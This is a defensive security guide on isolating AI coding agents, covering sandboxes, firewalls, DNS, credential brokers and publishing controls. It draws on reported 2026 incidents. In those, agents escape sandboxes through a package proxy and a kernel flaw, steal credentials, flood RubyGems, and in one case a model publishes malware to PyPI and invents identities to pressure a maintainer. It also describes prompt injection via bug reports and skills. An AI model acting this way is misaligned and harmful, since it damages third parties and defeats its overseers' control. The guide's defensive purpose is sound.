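Corelight solved the problem for five servers. It installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, started the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, staff started the servers 457 times and the installed packages never changed, Help Net Security reports. But a lock file can be out of date from the start. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who found the problem, checks the servers he maintains every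 night for known flaws and updates any affected server the next morning.

Instruction files, skills and the harness's settings should be read-only for the agent and any code it runs. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm altered harness settings. Protecting existing files is not enough, because code can also create new ones, as NVIDIA's library did. The harness should load instructions only from an approved copy outside the project folder. If it can't do that, the operator should compare the folder with the approved version before each session and after each build, and reject any new instruction file. The comparison should also flag invisible characters. An agent can still propose changes to its instructions, as long as a person reviews each change before it takes effect.

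Each tool should have only the permissions its task requires. In the example laboratory, agents use the issue tracker to read bug reports and add comments, so their tool server doesn't need permission to delete issues or invite users. This limit should apply to the server's process and login as well as to the list of tools in the harness. Approval to browse the web with the Puppeteer server also allowed starting any program, which only a restriction on the server's process would have prevented.

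Tools that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. If customers can file bug reports, an attacker can put instructions for the agent in one. An agent that can only read reports and write comments can do limited damage by following them, but one that can also read private code could copy that code into a public comment. The operator should approve the complete set of tools for each kind of task and remove any that the task doesn't need.

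Approval has to lapse when a component changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of malicious skills reached 1.7 million downloads. A new version, a new owner, a changed tool description or a request for more access should trigger a new check, which can be limited to what has changed.

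A skill's instructions can change after approval even if the approved file stays the same. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security company published a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web page for further instructions. After the skill passed every marketplace check, the company replaced the text on that page. AIR describes what appears to be the same experiment and says it gained control of more than 26,000 agents. An operator can prevent this by copying the linked instructions into the approved skill and removing the link. If the skill doesn't work without fetching fresh instructions, the operator should reject it.

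### Why remotely hosted tool servers can't be pinned

A remotely hosted tool server runs on its publisher's machines. The operator gets an address and a list of functions but no copy of the running code, so they can't freeze it or check it against a hash. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article by an OX researcher, warns that the server can run different code from what the publisher shows in a public repository. The publisher can also change the running code at any time without changing the address or version number.

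The address can also pass to a new owner. OX examined 15,465 publicly listed tool servers, which used 5,095 different hostnames. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server. The operator should delete the settings for servers that are no longer in use.

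If the publisher releases the code, the operator can run a pinned copy and avoid the problem. Otherwise, the operator can save the tools' names, descriptions and parameters at approval and have the harness compare them with the current ones at every connection. If anything differs, the harness disables the server until somebody has checked it. This catches new instructions in a tool's description, but it can't detect new code behind the same description or catch a malicious instruction in a result. The agent has to treat results from a remote server like text from an unknown web page.

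The people supervising the agent need protection from those results too. Island found that one in 123 tool servers returned output with control codes that could alter what a person sees in a terminal, for example by hiding text or rewriting a link. The harness should remove these codes before displaying the output, especially if someone relies on the display to approve commands.

Remote hosting does let a competent publisher fix a flaw for every customer at once. It is easiest to justify when the publisher already holds the data. If the example laboratory's issue tracker is a hosted service, using a tool server from the same company gives that company no data it doesn't already have. But if an unknown developer runs the tool server, the laboratory has to give that developer a login to the tracker, which the developer can use even when no agent is running.

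## Isolating the agent's code and limiting its outbound traffic

Checks on packages and tool servers will miss some malicious code, and an agent can also write harmful code itself. The sandbox has to isolate all of this code from the rest of the machine and limit what it can contact. Anthropic explains that both restrictions are necessary, because a compromised agent can send out any login key it can still read if only files are restricted, and can change files on the machine until it gains network access if only the network is restricted.

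### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, send data and start other programs. The kernel has full control of the machine, so a flaw in the code that handles a system call can give the calling program the same control. The four common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can call.

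Under process-level restrictions, the agent's code runs as an ordinary program on the host, but the operating system refuses some of its requests. macOS does this with a built-in system called Seatbelt. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool gives the program a limited view of the files and network, and a kernel feature called seccomp blocks chosen system calls. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) called Codex's isolation strong. Process-level restrictions suit an agent that works on a developer's own files, because they start instantly and need no separate copy of the project. But the code can often read most of the host's files, and it still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in any part of the kernel it can call exposes the whole machine.

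A container gives the code its own files, process list and network connection, so from the inside it looks like a separate machine. But all containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which handles their system calls, so a kernel flaw exposes all of them. Even without a flaw, an operator can undo the isolation by giving the sandbox access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to control the container software. Anthropic warns that a sandbox with this access effectively has access to the host.

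A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. It has its own networking code, for example, so the agent usually can't exploit a flaw in the host's networking code. To take over the host, the agent would normally need one flaw in gVisor and another in the few host functions that gVisor uses. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't run at all.

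A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and simulated hardware. If the agent exploits that kernel, it controls only the virtual machine. To escape it, the agent also needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), in the simulated disk or network card, or in the processor. The hypervisor and simulated devices contain much less code than a full kernel, though they have had serious flaws too. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the isolation methods it compares.

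| Kind of sandbox | Shared with the host | What a flaw in the shared part exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Process-level restrictions | Kernel and often most files | The whole machine |
| Container | Kernel | The host and its other containers |
| User-space kernel | A limited set of kernel functions | The host, if the agent has first taken over the user-space kernel |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, simulated devices and processor | The host and its other virtual machines |

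Virtual machines use more memory and make it harder for an agent to work on files outside them. OpenAI considered the disposable virtual machine built into Windows for Codex and called it "a much stronger box", but chose process-level restrictions because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include the virtual machine. That is sensible for a product on personal laptops. A laboratory that starts thousands of fresh sandboxes has no such files to reach, so it has much less reason to accept a shared kernel.

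Vyskočil and colleagues built Terok, an open-source environment that runs coding agents in containers by default and in small virtual machines as an experimental option. They trust the host's kernel and leave container escapes out of their threat model. For a model that can find kernel flaws, the virtual machine is the better option, even though it still lacks a few features.

On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI does not explain how, and it reports no agent breaking out of such a virtual machine. The lack of reported escapes is only weak evidence that the virtual machines would have contained the agents, because the agents had an easier way out through the package proxy.

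### Why the kernel needs fast patches

The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July, CVE-2026-53362, was in the code that splits network data into smaller pieces. The kernel did not check whether the data would fit into the memory set aside for it, so a program in a container could overwrite other memory and take control of the host. The fix adds the missing check.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) appeared on 1 July, and Red Hat released a fixed kernel for version 10.2 of its Linux system the next day. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) dates a researcher's demonstration of the flaw to 4 July. Red Hat's fix was 17 days old when OpenAI's agents used the flaw. OpenAI has not said which version of Linux the machine ran, so the fix for that version may have come later. If it came at about the same time, an operator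 who patched within a week would have closed the flaw ten days before the agents used it.

The agents noticed that the machine's kernel was out of date, downloaded the public exploit and adapted it, so they did not have to discover the flaw themselves. Without internet access they would have had more work to do, although a capable model might have worked out the flaw from the published fix.

According to *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* (Smith, 2026), CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August. That was 39 days after OpenAI's agents had used it. An operator who waits for official confirmation of attacks before patching therefore leaves a machine that runs an agent's code exposed for far too long.

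A machine keeps the old kernel in memory until it restarts, as Smith points out, so installing the new one isn't enough. Operators often postpone restarts to avoid interrupting long runs. They can instead give each machine a maximum age of, say, a week, after which it accepts no new runs, finishes the current ones and restarts from an up-to-date image. If a flaw has a public exploit, the operator should stop the runs and restart immediately.

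The agents used the flaw on the package proxy's machine, outside their own sandboxes. Machines that host permitted services therefore need patches as quickly as those that host sandboxes. The kernel inside a small virtual machine also needs prompt patches, because an agent that controls the kernel can switch off any firewall or logging program running there.

Many sandboxes rely on user namespaces, a Linux feature that can also expose the kernel. It lets ordinary programs create the private network environment needed to exploit the flaw. Red Hat's temporary workaround is to turn the feature off, which prevents this exploit but breaks many containers and sandboxes, including those that use bubblewrap. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict user namespaces by default, and Anthropic's instructions for those versions allow them for bubblewrap but not for the commands it runs. That should keep the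 sandbox working without giving the agent the same access to the kernel.

New kernel flaws keep appearing. *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) describes one from October that had been in Linux for 13 years and gives an ordinary user full control. A public exploit already exists. Given the 948 other flaws from OpenAI's search, mentioned earlier, operators should expect to replace kernels routinely for some time.

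### Controlling outbound traffic

In the example laboratory, the firewall should deny all traffic by default, and the operator then allows connections to each of the four permitted services on the one port it uses. The default rule has to cover traffic to the laboratory's internal machines as well as every protocol over both IPv4 and IPv6, since blocking only web traffic leaves other ways out. OpenAI's alert of 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program probes many machines to find which services are reachable.

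The firewall must run where the agent can't change it. If it runs inside the container, it protects the network only until some code there gains administrator rights. It is better to run it on the host, outside the sandbox, and better still on a separate network device. Terok runs its firewall outside the container and logs the traffic it allows and refuses.

DNS lookups need their own control. If the sandbox can look up any name, code inside it can leak data without making any other connection, because it can put the data in the name, and the lookup travels to whoever runs the server for that name. The sandbox should therefore be able to look up only permitted names or, better, have no DNS access and leave lookups to a filtering proxy outside, as Claude Code does for programs that use its proxy.

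An attacker who controls an allowed domain name can also point it at an internal address, such as that of the cloud metadata service that issues login credentials. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has blocked names that resolve only to the machine itself or to special addresses like the metadata service's. Earlier versions connected to whatever address the name resolved to. The proxy still accepts an allowed name that resolves to a private company network, so a second firewall should block any internal machine the agent doesn't need.

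OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar check in Codex, which also blocks private addresses. OpenAI warns that the check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the DNS answer can change between the check and the connection. To prevent this, the proxy has to connect to the exact address it checked. OpenAI advises anyone who expects hostile DNS answers to enforce the limits at a lower layer too.

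The list of permitted destinations should contain exact names wherever possible. An entry for a large site such as github.com lets the agent reach everything users publish there, and an agent with a login may also be able to upload data. Many filtering proxies can read only the name that a program gives when it opens an encrypted connection. If a permitted site shares a hosting network with other sites, the program can give the permitted name and reach one of the others. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in Claude Code's built-in proxy. A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the name given with the one requested inside the connection, but it can also read every password that passes through it, and its extra code may have flaws.

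Finally, the laboratory needs a second firewall, at the edge of the network, that no workload or permitted service can change. It blocks all traffic from the sandbox hosts to the internet and allows the package proxy to contact only its registries. The first firewall, on each host, allows a sandbox to contact only the four services, but an agent that takes over the host can turn it off. Even then, the second firewall stops the agent from connecting to the internet directly.

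The two firewalls also need separate administrator logins. After OpenAI's agents gained control of a cluster on 19 July, they found cloud credentials and used them to create load balancers, which receive traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. The credentials allowed the change, so no firewall software had to fail. OpenAI has since blocked the creation of such load balancers and put two separate layers of network control around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.

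### Enforced rules and settings that a program can ignore

Many programs read a proxy's address from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to each program when it starts. If a harness limits traffic only by setting this variable, programs that don't read it will bypass the proxy. Even an agent that isn't hostile can get around the limit, since many database programs never read the variable.

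According to OpenAI, an early version of Codex for Windows tried to block network access by changing the proxy settings and replacing common network tools with dummy programs. Any program that opened its own connection could bypass both measures. The redesigned version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, so that firewall rules can block everything those accounts send (InfoQ, 2026). OpenAI still offers the weaker method as a fallback on computers where the user can't set up these accounts.

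Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses the same proxy settings safely by running commands in a network environment whose only connection is to the proxy. A program that ignores the settings can't connect at all, so the limit doesn't depend on programs following them. This is inconvenient for users of database programs.

An agent can get around a list of forbidden commands, just as it can get around proxy settings. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that could not run the version-control program git and instead did the same work from a Python script. The rule checked only the command's name, so it did not prevent the effect the operator wanted to block. An operator can test any limit on outbound traffic by writing a small program that ignores the harness's settings and tries to connect directly. If the connection succeeds, the limit works only for programs that choose to follow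 it.

### What Codex and Claude Code do by default

Defaults matter because many people never change them. The table compares the defaults of two of the main coding agents, using Codex documentation from June 2026 and Claude Code documentation from October and November.

| Product | Isolation by default | Outbound traffic by default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on macOS and Linux | Process-level sandbox; can write only in the project and temporary folders | Off for commands |
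| Codex on Windows | Windows sandbox, with a stronger and a weaker mode | Off for commands |
| Codex in the cloud | Container that OpenAI manages | On during setup, then off |
| Claude Code on macOS and Linux | Sandbox off | No sandbox limit |
| Claude Code on Windows | No sandbox, except inside the Linux subsystem | No sandbox limit |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Virtual machine that Anthropic manages | Default allowlist |

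On a developer's own machine, Codex has the safer defaults. Claude Code normally asks for permission before running a command that could change something, but people tire of these requests and approve them too easily. In the cloud, Codex has the stricter network rule, while Claude Code has the stronger isolation if its virtual machine is compared with an ordinary container. OpenAI may also run its containers inside virtual machines, but the documentation doesn't describe that layer.

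If a Codex user turns on network access for commands, those commands can contact any address unless the user separately turns on destination filtering. OpenAI is stricter with its own employees. Its managed rules permit expected destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the list of permitted domains starts empty, and the user approves new ones as commands need them. Sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer, including those containing passwords. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless the operator has set `failIfUnavailable`, which stops it from starting. Claude Code may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox unless `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false. In the mode that skips permission requests, commands can contact unlisted domains unless `strictAllowlist`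 is on.

Even with those settings, the sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file tools, its local tool servers or the scripts that run at set points in a session. Anthropic therefore says the command sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. For an agent with access to valuable systems, the virtual machine is worth the extra setup.

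### When two barriers can fail together

Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers to reach the internet, and each has a 5% chance of holding a flaw that the agent can exploit. As before, the 5% is an invented figure. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both barriers fail is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

If two barriers each have a one in 20 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 400. This assumes that the failure of one barrier doesn't make the other more likely to fail.

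A single kernel flaw can defeat both a container and a firewall on the same host, because the host's kernel isolates the container and applies the firewall's rules. An agent that exploits the flaw to take over the host can escape the container and change the rules.

Let s be the chance of a flaw in the shared part that defeats both barriers. If each barrier still has a total failure chance of 5%, and their other flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is

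s + (0.05 − s)² / (1 − s).

| Chance of a flaw in the shared part | Chance that both barriers fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw more than quadruples the probability that both barriers fail, from 0.25% to 1.2%. Adding a third barrier exposed to the same flaw lowers that probability only to 1.0%. If all the barriers were independent, adding a third would lower it from 0.25% to about 0.01%. The operator therefore gains more from moving one firewall to separate hardware than from adding another on the same host.

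A shared service can also provide a route around both barriers. Suppose the sandbox and the firewall are independent, but a package proxy with its own internet connection has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw. The agent can now get out by defeating both barriers or by using the proxy, and the total chance is

1 − (1 − 0.0025) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 5.2%.

The second barrier loses almost all its benefit. Something close to this happened at OpenAI on 9 July, when the outbound controls blocked an agent's direct connection but did not apply to the proxy.

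The model is another common cause of failure, because the same agent attacks both barriers and nobody knows exactly how capable it is. Suppose there is an even chance that it can defeat each barrier 1% of the time or 9% of the time, for an average of 5%. The chance that it defeats both is then the average of 0.01% and 0.81%, or 0.41%, rather than the 0.25% found by multiplying 5% by 5%. This is true even if the barriers have nothing in common, so separate hardware can't remove the dependence. Any estimate based on tests of an older model will also be too low for a much more capable one.

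### Weak sandboxes or stronger models

Engineers disagree about what the escapes of 2026 show about sandboxes. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that a poorly built sandbox is easy to escape and that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome. Horatau's criticism of OpenAI's design, described earlier, is similar. OpenAI, by contrast, stresses that models can now find unknown flaws and combine them quickly, and concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

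Many of the reported facts support the critics. The package proxy had an open internet connection before and after its repair, all agents shared one login to it, and a publicly known kernel flaw was still unfixed on 19 July. OpenAI also found a case in training where an agent's browser ran with full administrator rights. The agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to do this, so the agent used the browser's rights to take over the machine and change the time. Running the browser under an ordinary account would have removed that route. All of these weaknesses can be fixed with existing methods.

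The agents escaped through a proxy outside the sandbox. The article in TechRadar mistakenly says they got around a proxy inside it, and recommends a boundary below the level of ordinary applications. OpenAI already had such a boundary, which held on 9 July but didn't cover the proxy. The article was based on early public statements that described the environment only as highly isolated.

The agents found unknown flaws in the proxy quickly, partly because of bad design and partly because they were looking for a way to exploit its open connection. Most earlier software would not have looked for one and would have left the connection unused.

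Forrester, a research and advisory company, combines the two explanations: OpenAI treated the sandbox as reliable while running models that it was pushing to overcome obstacles. This account fits the facts best, because the models' ability explains how they found the flaws and the sandbox's design explains why a flaw in one package server let them reach the internet.

The models' instructions also played a part. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An operator should use these instructions but not count them as a barrier in the calculation above, since a model can disregard them and an attacker can try to override them through prompt injection.

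A better sandbox would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, as the critics say. But the incident didn't involve a well-built sandbox, so it doesn't show that one can safely be the only barrier. Evidence from elsewhere, such as GPT-6 Astra's escape from a hardened browser's sandbox, gives reason to doubt that it can.

OpenAI's changes since July address both explanations. On 20 July, it began requiring small virtual machines for all workloads in the affected research environment and at first denied them all outbound access. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads can still reach. This last change is probably the most important, because stronger virtual machines would not have stopped the agents from using the proxy, which they could contact without leaving their sandboxes.

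## Limiting what the agent can log in to and publish

A firewall can restrict an agent to four services, but it doesn't control what the agent does after logging in to one of them, which depends on the credential. One credential for the example laboratory's code server might let an agent read a single project, while another might let it change every project and start jobs on the build machines.

### How a credential makes a small flaw worse

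A flaw often lets an attacker control only one program or read only some of its files. If one of those files contains a password, the attacker can use it to log in to other systems without finding another flaw.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents used a flaw in a Hugging Face server to retrieve the server's settings. The flaw let the agent read files but not run commands. The settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and by 05:04 those credentials were on the agents' message board, according to OpenAI. An agent in another test run took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

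Two agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers through the same flaw, and how far each got from there depended on the scope of the credentials it obtained. One got temporary credentials that let it read information about a single machine, and Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for more. The other found a credential that gave it access to another secret, which belonged to the system that manages access to the company's clusters. With that secret, it could list about 54 clusters and read one of them with administrator rights.

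### One login for all runs or one for each

The Artifactory login that OpenAI's agents shared made both the message board and the June takeover easier. In June, an agent used the login to get a genuine renewal token, which it needed to exploit the flaw in Artifactory's token renewal. OpenAI stopped giving the login to new workloads nearly eight weeks after the first message appeared.

Alternatively, the harness can request a new login at the start of each run. This login permits only downloads from named repositories, and it expires when the run ends.

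| | One login for all runs | A new read-only login for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Downloads and, at OpenAI, uploads | Downloads from named repositories |
| Lifetime | Until somebody changes it | Until the run ends |
| Record in the proxy's log | Some agent made the request | This run made the request |
| Cutting off one agent | Everyone needs a new login | The operator cancels one login |

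Suppose an agent leaks its login halfway through a six-hour run. If the login is valid only for that run, it works for another three hours. If the laboratory instead uses a shared login and changes it every 90 days, a login leaked at a random moment works for another 45 days on average, or 360 times as long.

With a read-only login, OpenAI's agents could not have started the message board without exploiting a flaw. A read-only login might also have prevented the June takeover, if the agents could not have used it to get a renewal token. It would not have stopped them from reaching the internet through Artifactory, which they did again on 8 July, after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared login.

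Some runs last longer than a short-lived login. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems, described below, each took 10 to 34 hours of active work. The harness can renew the login from outside the sandbox. The agent should not be able to renew it, because it could then keep its access indefinitely.

Short-lived logins also give no protection if an agent obtains the key the server uses to sign them. The agents that found Artifactory's signing key on 19 July could create new administrator logins at any time, so, as OpenAI points out, they didn't need to leave anything running in the proxy. After a break-in, the operator has to replace the signing key as well as cancel existing logins.

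### Letting an agent use a secret it can't see

A broker, a small service outside the sandbox, can hold passwords and other secrets and make requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use them without holding them itself.

When an agent in the example laboratory wants to comment on a bug report, it sends the comment to the broker without any credentials. The broker identifies the run from the sandbox's network connection, because the agent could give a false name. It checks that this run may comment on bug reports, adds the issue tracker's key and sends the request to the tracker's fixed address. Before passing on the tracker's response, the broker removes any copy of the key, because some services repeat a caller's credentials in their replies. OpenAI lists such replies among the ways its agents collected credentials.

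An agent or attacker that takes over the sandbox can't steal a key or post it on a message board, because the sandbox doesn't contain one. But the agent can still do anything the broker permits. If the bug tracker's key can delete bug reports and the broker forwards every request, a prompt injection can make the agent delete them all. The broker therefore needs a short list of permitted actions, and the key should allow little more than those.

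The broker also becomes a valuable target, because anyone who takes it over gets every secret it holds. It belongs on the list of what the agent can reach. It should contain as little code as possible and never let the agent choose where requests go, because that could allow server-side request forgery (SSRF). A laboratory with very sensitive systems can run a separate broker for them.

An agent can use other people's secrets even if the operator hides its own. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and a login for a storage service in a public archive of pasted text. The operator can't cancel these, but the broker can remove any login that the agent supplies and refuse every request that would change something on an outside site. If OpenAI's WebCache had enforced both rules, the agents could not have used it to set up their relay on Hugging Face in May.

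The sandbox itself can also contain credentials. Before a run, the operator should search the starting image, the project's files and their history for passwords, and the harness should not pass its own environment variables to the agent's commands. The operator should also search test material, because in the case that follows, the model used credentials it found in its task to reach the internet.

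### How Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In one of the six, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI.

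The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, built the environment. According to the instructions, the environment had no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) follows the run through 1,881 actions. The model was on the internet by action 30. It had also read setup instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the company to install the package. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, identifies the package as `mlflow-ui`, a believable name because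 MLflow is a widely used machine-learning tool.

Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address. The model tried many email providers but could not get an address without a phone number. It then tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, without success. Finally, it found a free provider of disposable addresses that PyPI had not blocked. The model took about 1,300 actions between first trying to get an address and publishing the package.

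The model published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner exposed its login details during the installation, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. The run timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

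Accounts differ on how long this took. Anthropic said in July that the package was online for roughly an hour, and in September that PyPI had removed it within an hour. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says the attack infected 15 systems in 90 minutes. noze took its figures from Anthropic's assessment, so an hour is probably the better estimate of how long the package was online, and the 90 minutes may cover a longer part of the attack.

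Waiting even one day before installing a new release would have protected an ordinary user from a package that was online for an hour, but scanners have to install new releases immediately, so a delay can't protect them.

### Anthropic's two explanations

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The model had been told it was offline, and its written reasoning treated everything it encountered as part of the exercise. Early in the run, it considered whether the internet was real and noted that publishing the package there would then be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026.

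In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. Biased reasoning here means that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only 1% as signs of the real internet, had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not considered the question for the rest. The 79% and the 1% are not quite comparable, because nobody asked the model this question during the run. The 72% is stronger evidence of bias, since the copies judged at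 most 21% of the same results to be simulated.

Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the package index was real. The signs raised the share of restarts in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of restarts with or without them. Only a plain statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and in 22% of those restarts it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

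In the test most useful to operators, Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. In a run with more than a thousand actions, a ban on publishing in the opening instructions may therefore have little effect by the time the agent tries to publish, although Anthropic did not test intervals that long.

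Another test that July suggests that telling an agent its target is real may not be enough to stop it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports on a joint review by Anthropic and the UK's AISI, which had been running the test. After failing to get into a simulated network, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed. In AISI's later experiments, the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

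Anthropic says an open internet connection let the model reach PyPI, and the model's reasoning led it to continue through bot checks, phone verification and a search for money. None of these steps belongs in an exercise. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments. Operators can do more about the connection than about the reasoning, so they should check for unintended internet access before a run begins.

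Anthropic's review gives little indication of how often a model would do this. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs went online. The July search also missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's machine and found a password there that gave it administrator rights. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

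METR, one of the two groups that investigated OpenAI's agents, has agreed to examine the four incidents independently. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Counted from the September assessment, that period would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. Until it does, the account of the model's reasoning rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own product. Anthropic has released the transcript of the PyPI run, so others can check part of that account.

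Newer models do better in Anthropic's simulations of such exercises, which include chances to publish malicious packages. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Anthropic's tests also try to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Anthropic now treats publishing as a separate risk to measure. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public registries.

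### What agents did on RubyGems

Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, agents flooded RubyGems, the main Ruby registry, with packages. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) reconstructed the attack from the packages left behind in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. The earliest package dates from 5 May, and the agents submitted more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May.

Security companies noticed the packages at the time and named the campaign GemStuffer, but could not work out its purpose. The packages retrieved public pages from the websites of British local councils. Kitts and colleagues conclude that the agents had been given tasks that involved looking things up on the web. This would explain the odd target, since an agent that couldn't open a web page directly could publish a package and have somebody else's server fetch the page.

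One such server belonged to RubyDoc.info, a website that builds documentation for Ruby packages. The agents got it to run their code. As with install scripts, the mistake was trusting packages from strangers to run programs while being processed. A documentation service should either read packages without running them or build each one in a sandbox with no network connection.

The agents also tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys through a previously unreported flaw in the registry's server. A program with a user's key can act as that user, so a thief could publish new versions of established packages. Other people later found the flaw independently, and it has since been fixed. Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded, because they had the packages but not the agents' reasoning.

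Their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was indirect. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 listed "oai" as their author. Anyone could have chosen those letters, so this proved little on its own. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents were involved. RubyGems found no evidence that the agents took any keys, but how reassuring that is depends on how much the registry's logs from May recorded.

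The agents did harm even without stolen keys. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May, and its staff removed more than 500 packages. The agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June.

### Keeping agents from publishing

Most agents never need to publish anything, so the operator can make it impossible. They should have no email inbox, phone number or means of payment, because they would need these to open accounts. An agent in a sandbox with a short outbound allowlist already can't reach sign-up pages. An agent that browses the web is harder to restrict, because a website may use the same kind of request for a search as for a registration form. The operator can let such an agent read pages freely and require approval before it submits any form that isn't a search.

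Agents should also have no permission to upload packages to public registries or the company's own. A firewall can enforce this for PyPI, which uses different addresses for uploads and downloads. npm uses one address for both, so a gateway has to inspect each request and refuse any that would change the registry. Publishing tokens on a developer's laptop are also a risk, because an agent running under the developer's account can usually read them.

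If publishing is part of the task, the agent can use a private registry inside the sandbox. In Anthropic's test, a stand-in for PyPI on the test network would have let Mythos 5 try its plan on only the fictional company. The people building such a test also have to block every route to the real registry.

Some agents maintain software and have to release it. Such an agent can build the package and hand it to a release job outside the sandbox. The job shows a person the package's name, its destination and every change since the last version. The person approves a specific file, identified by its hash, and the job publishes only that file. The release job alone has a publishing credential, which should cover a single package and expire within minutes.

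A person can more realistically approve every release than every command, because an agent may run hundreds of commands in an hour but publish only once a week. The approver should judge the actual changes, not the agent's description of them. A colleague's endorsement should count only if it comes through a company account, because Mythos 5 invented people to vouch for its code.

Approval has to come before any automatic step that could do damage. On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to upload a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and propose merging it. Nobody accepted the change, and it was never released. But the proposal had already started Hugging Face's automatic tests, which ran the agents' code and let it contact an outside address, as OpenAI reports. Tests on unapproved code should therefore run without credentials or a network connection.

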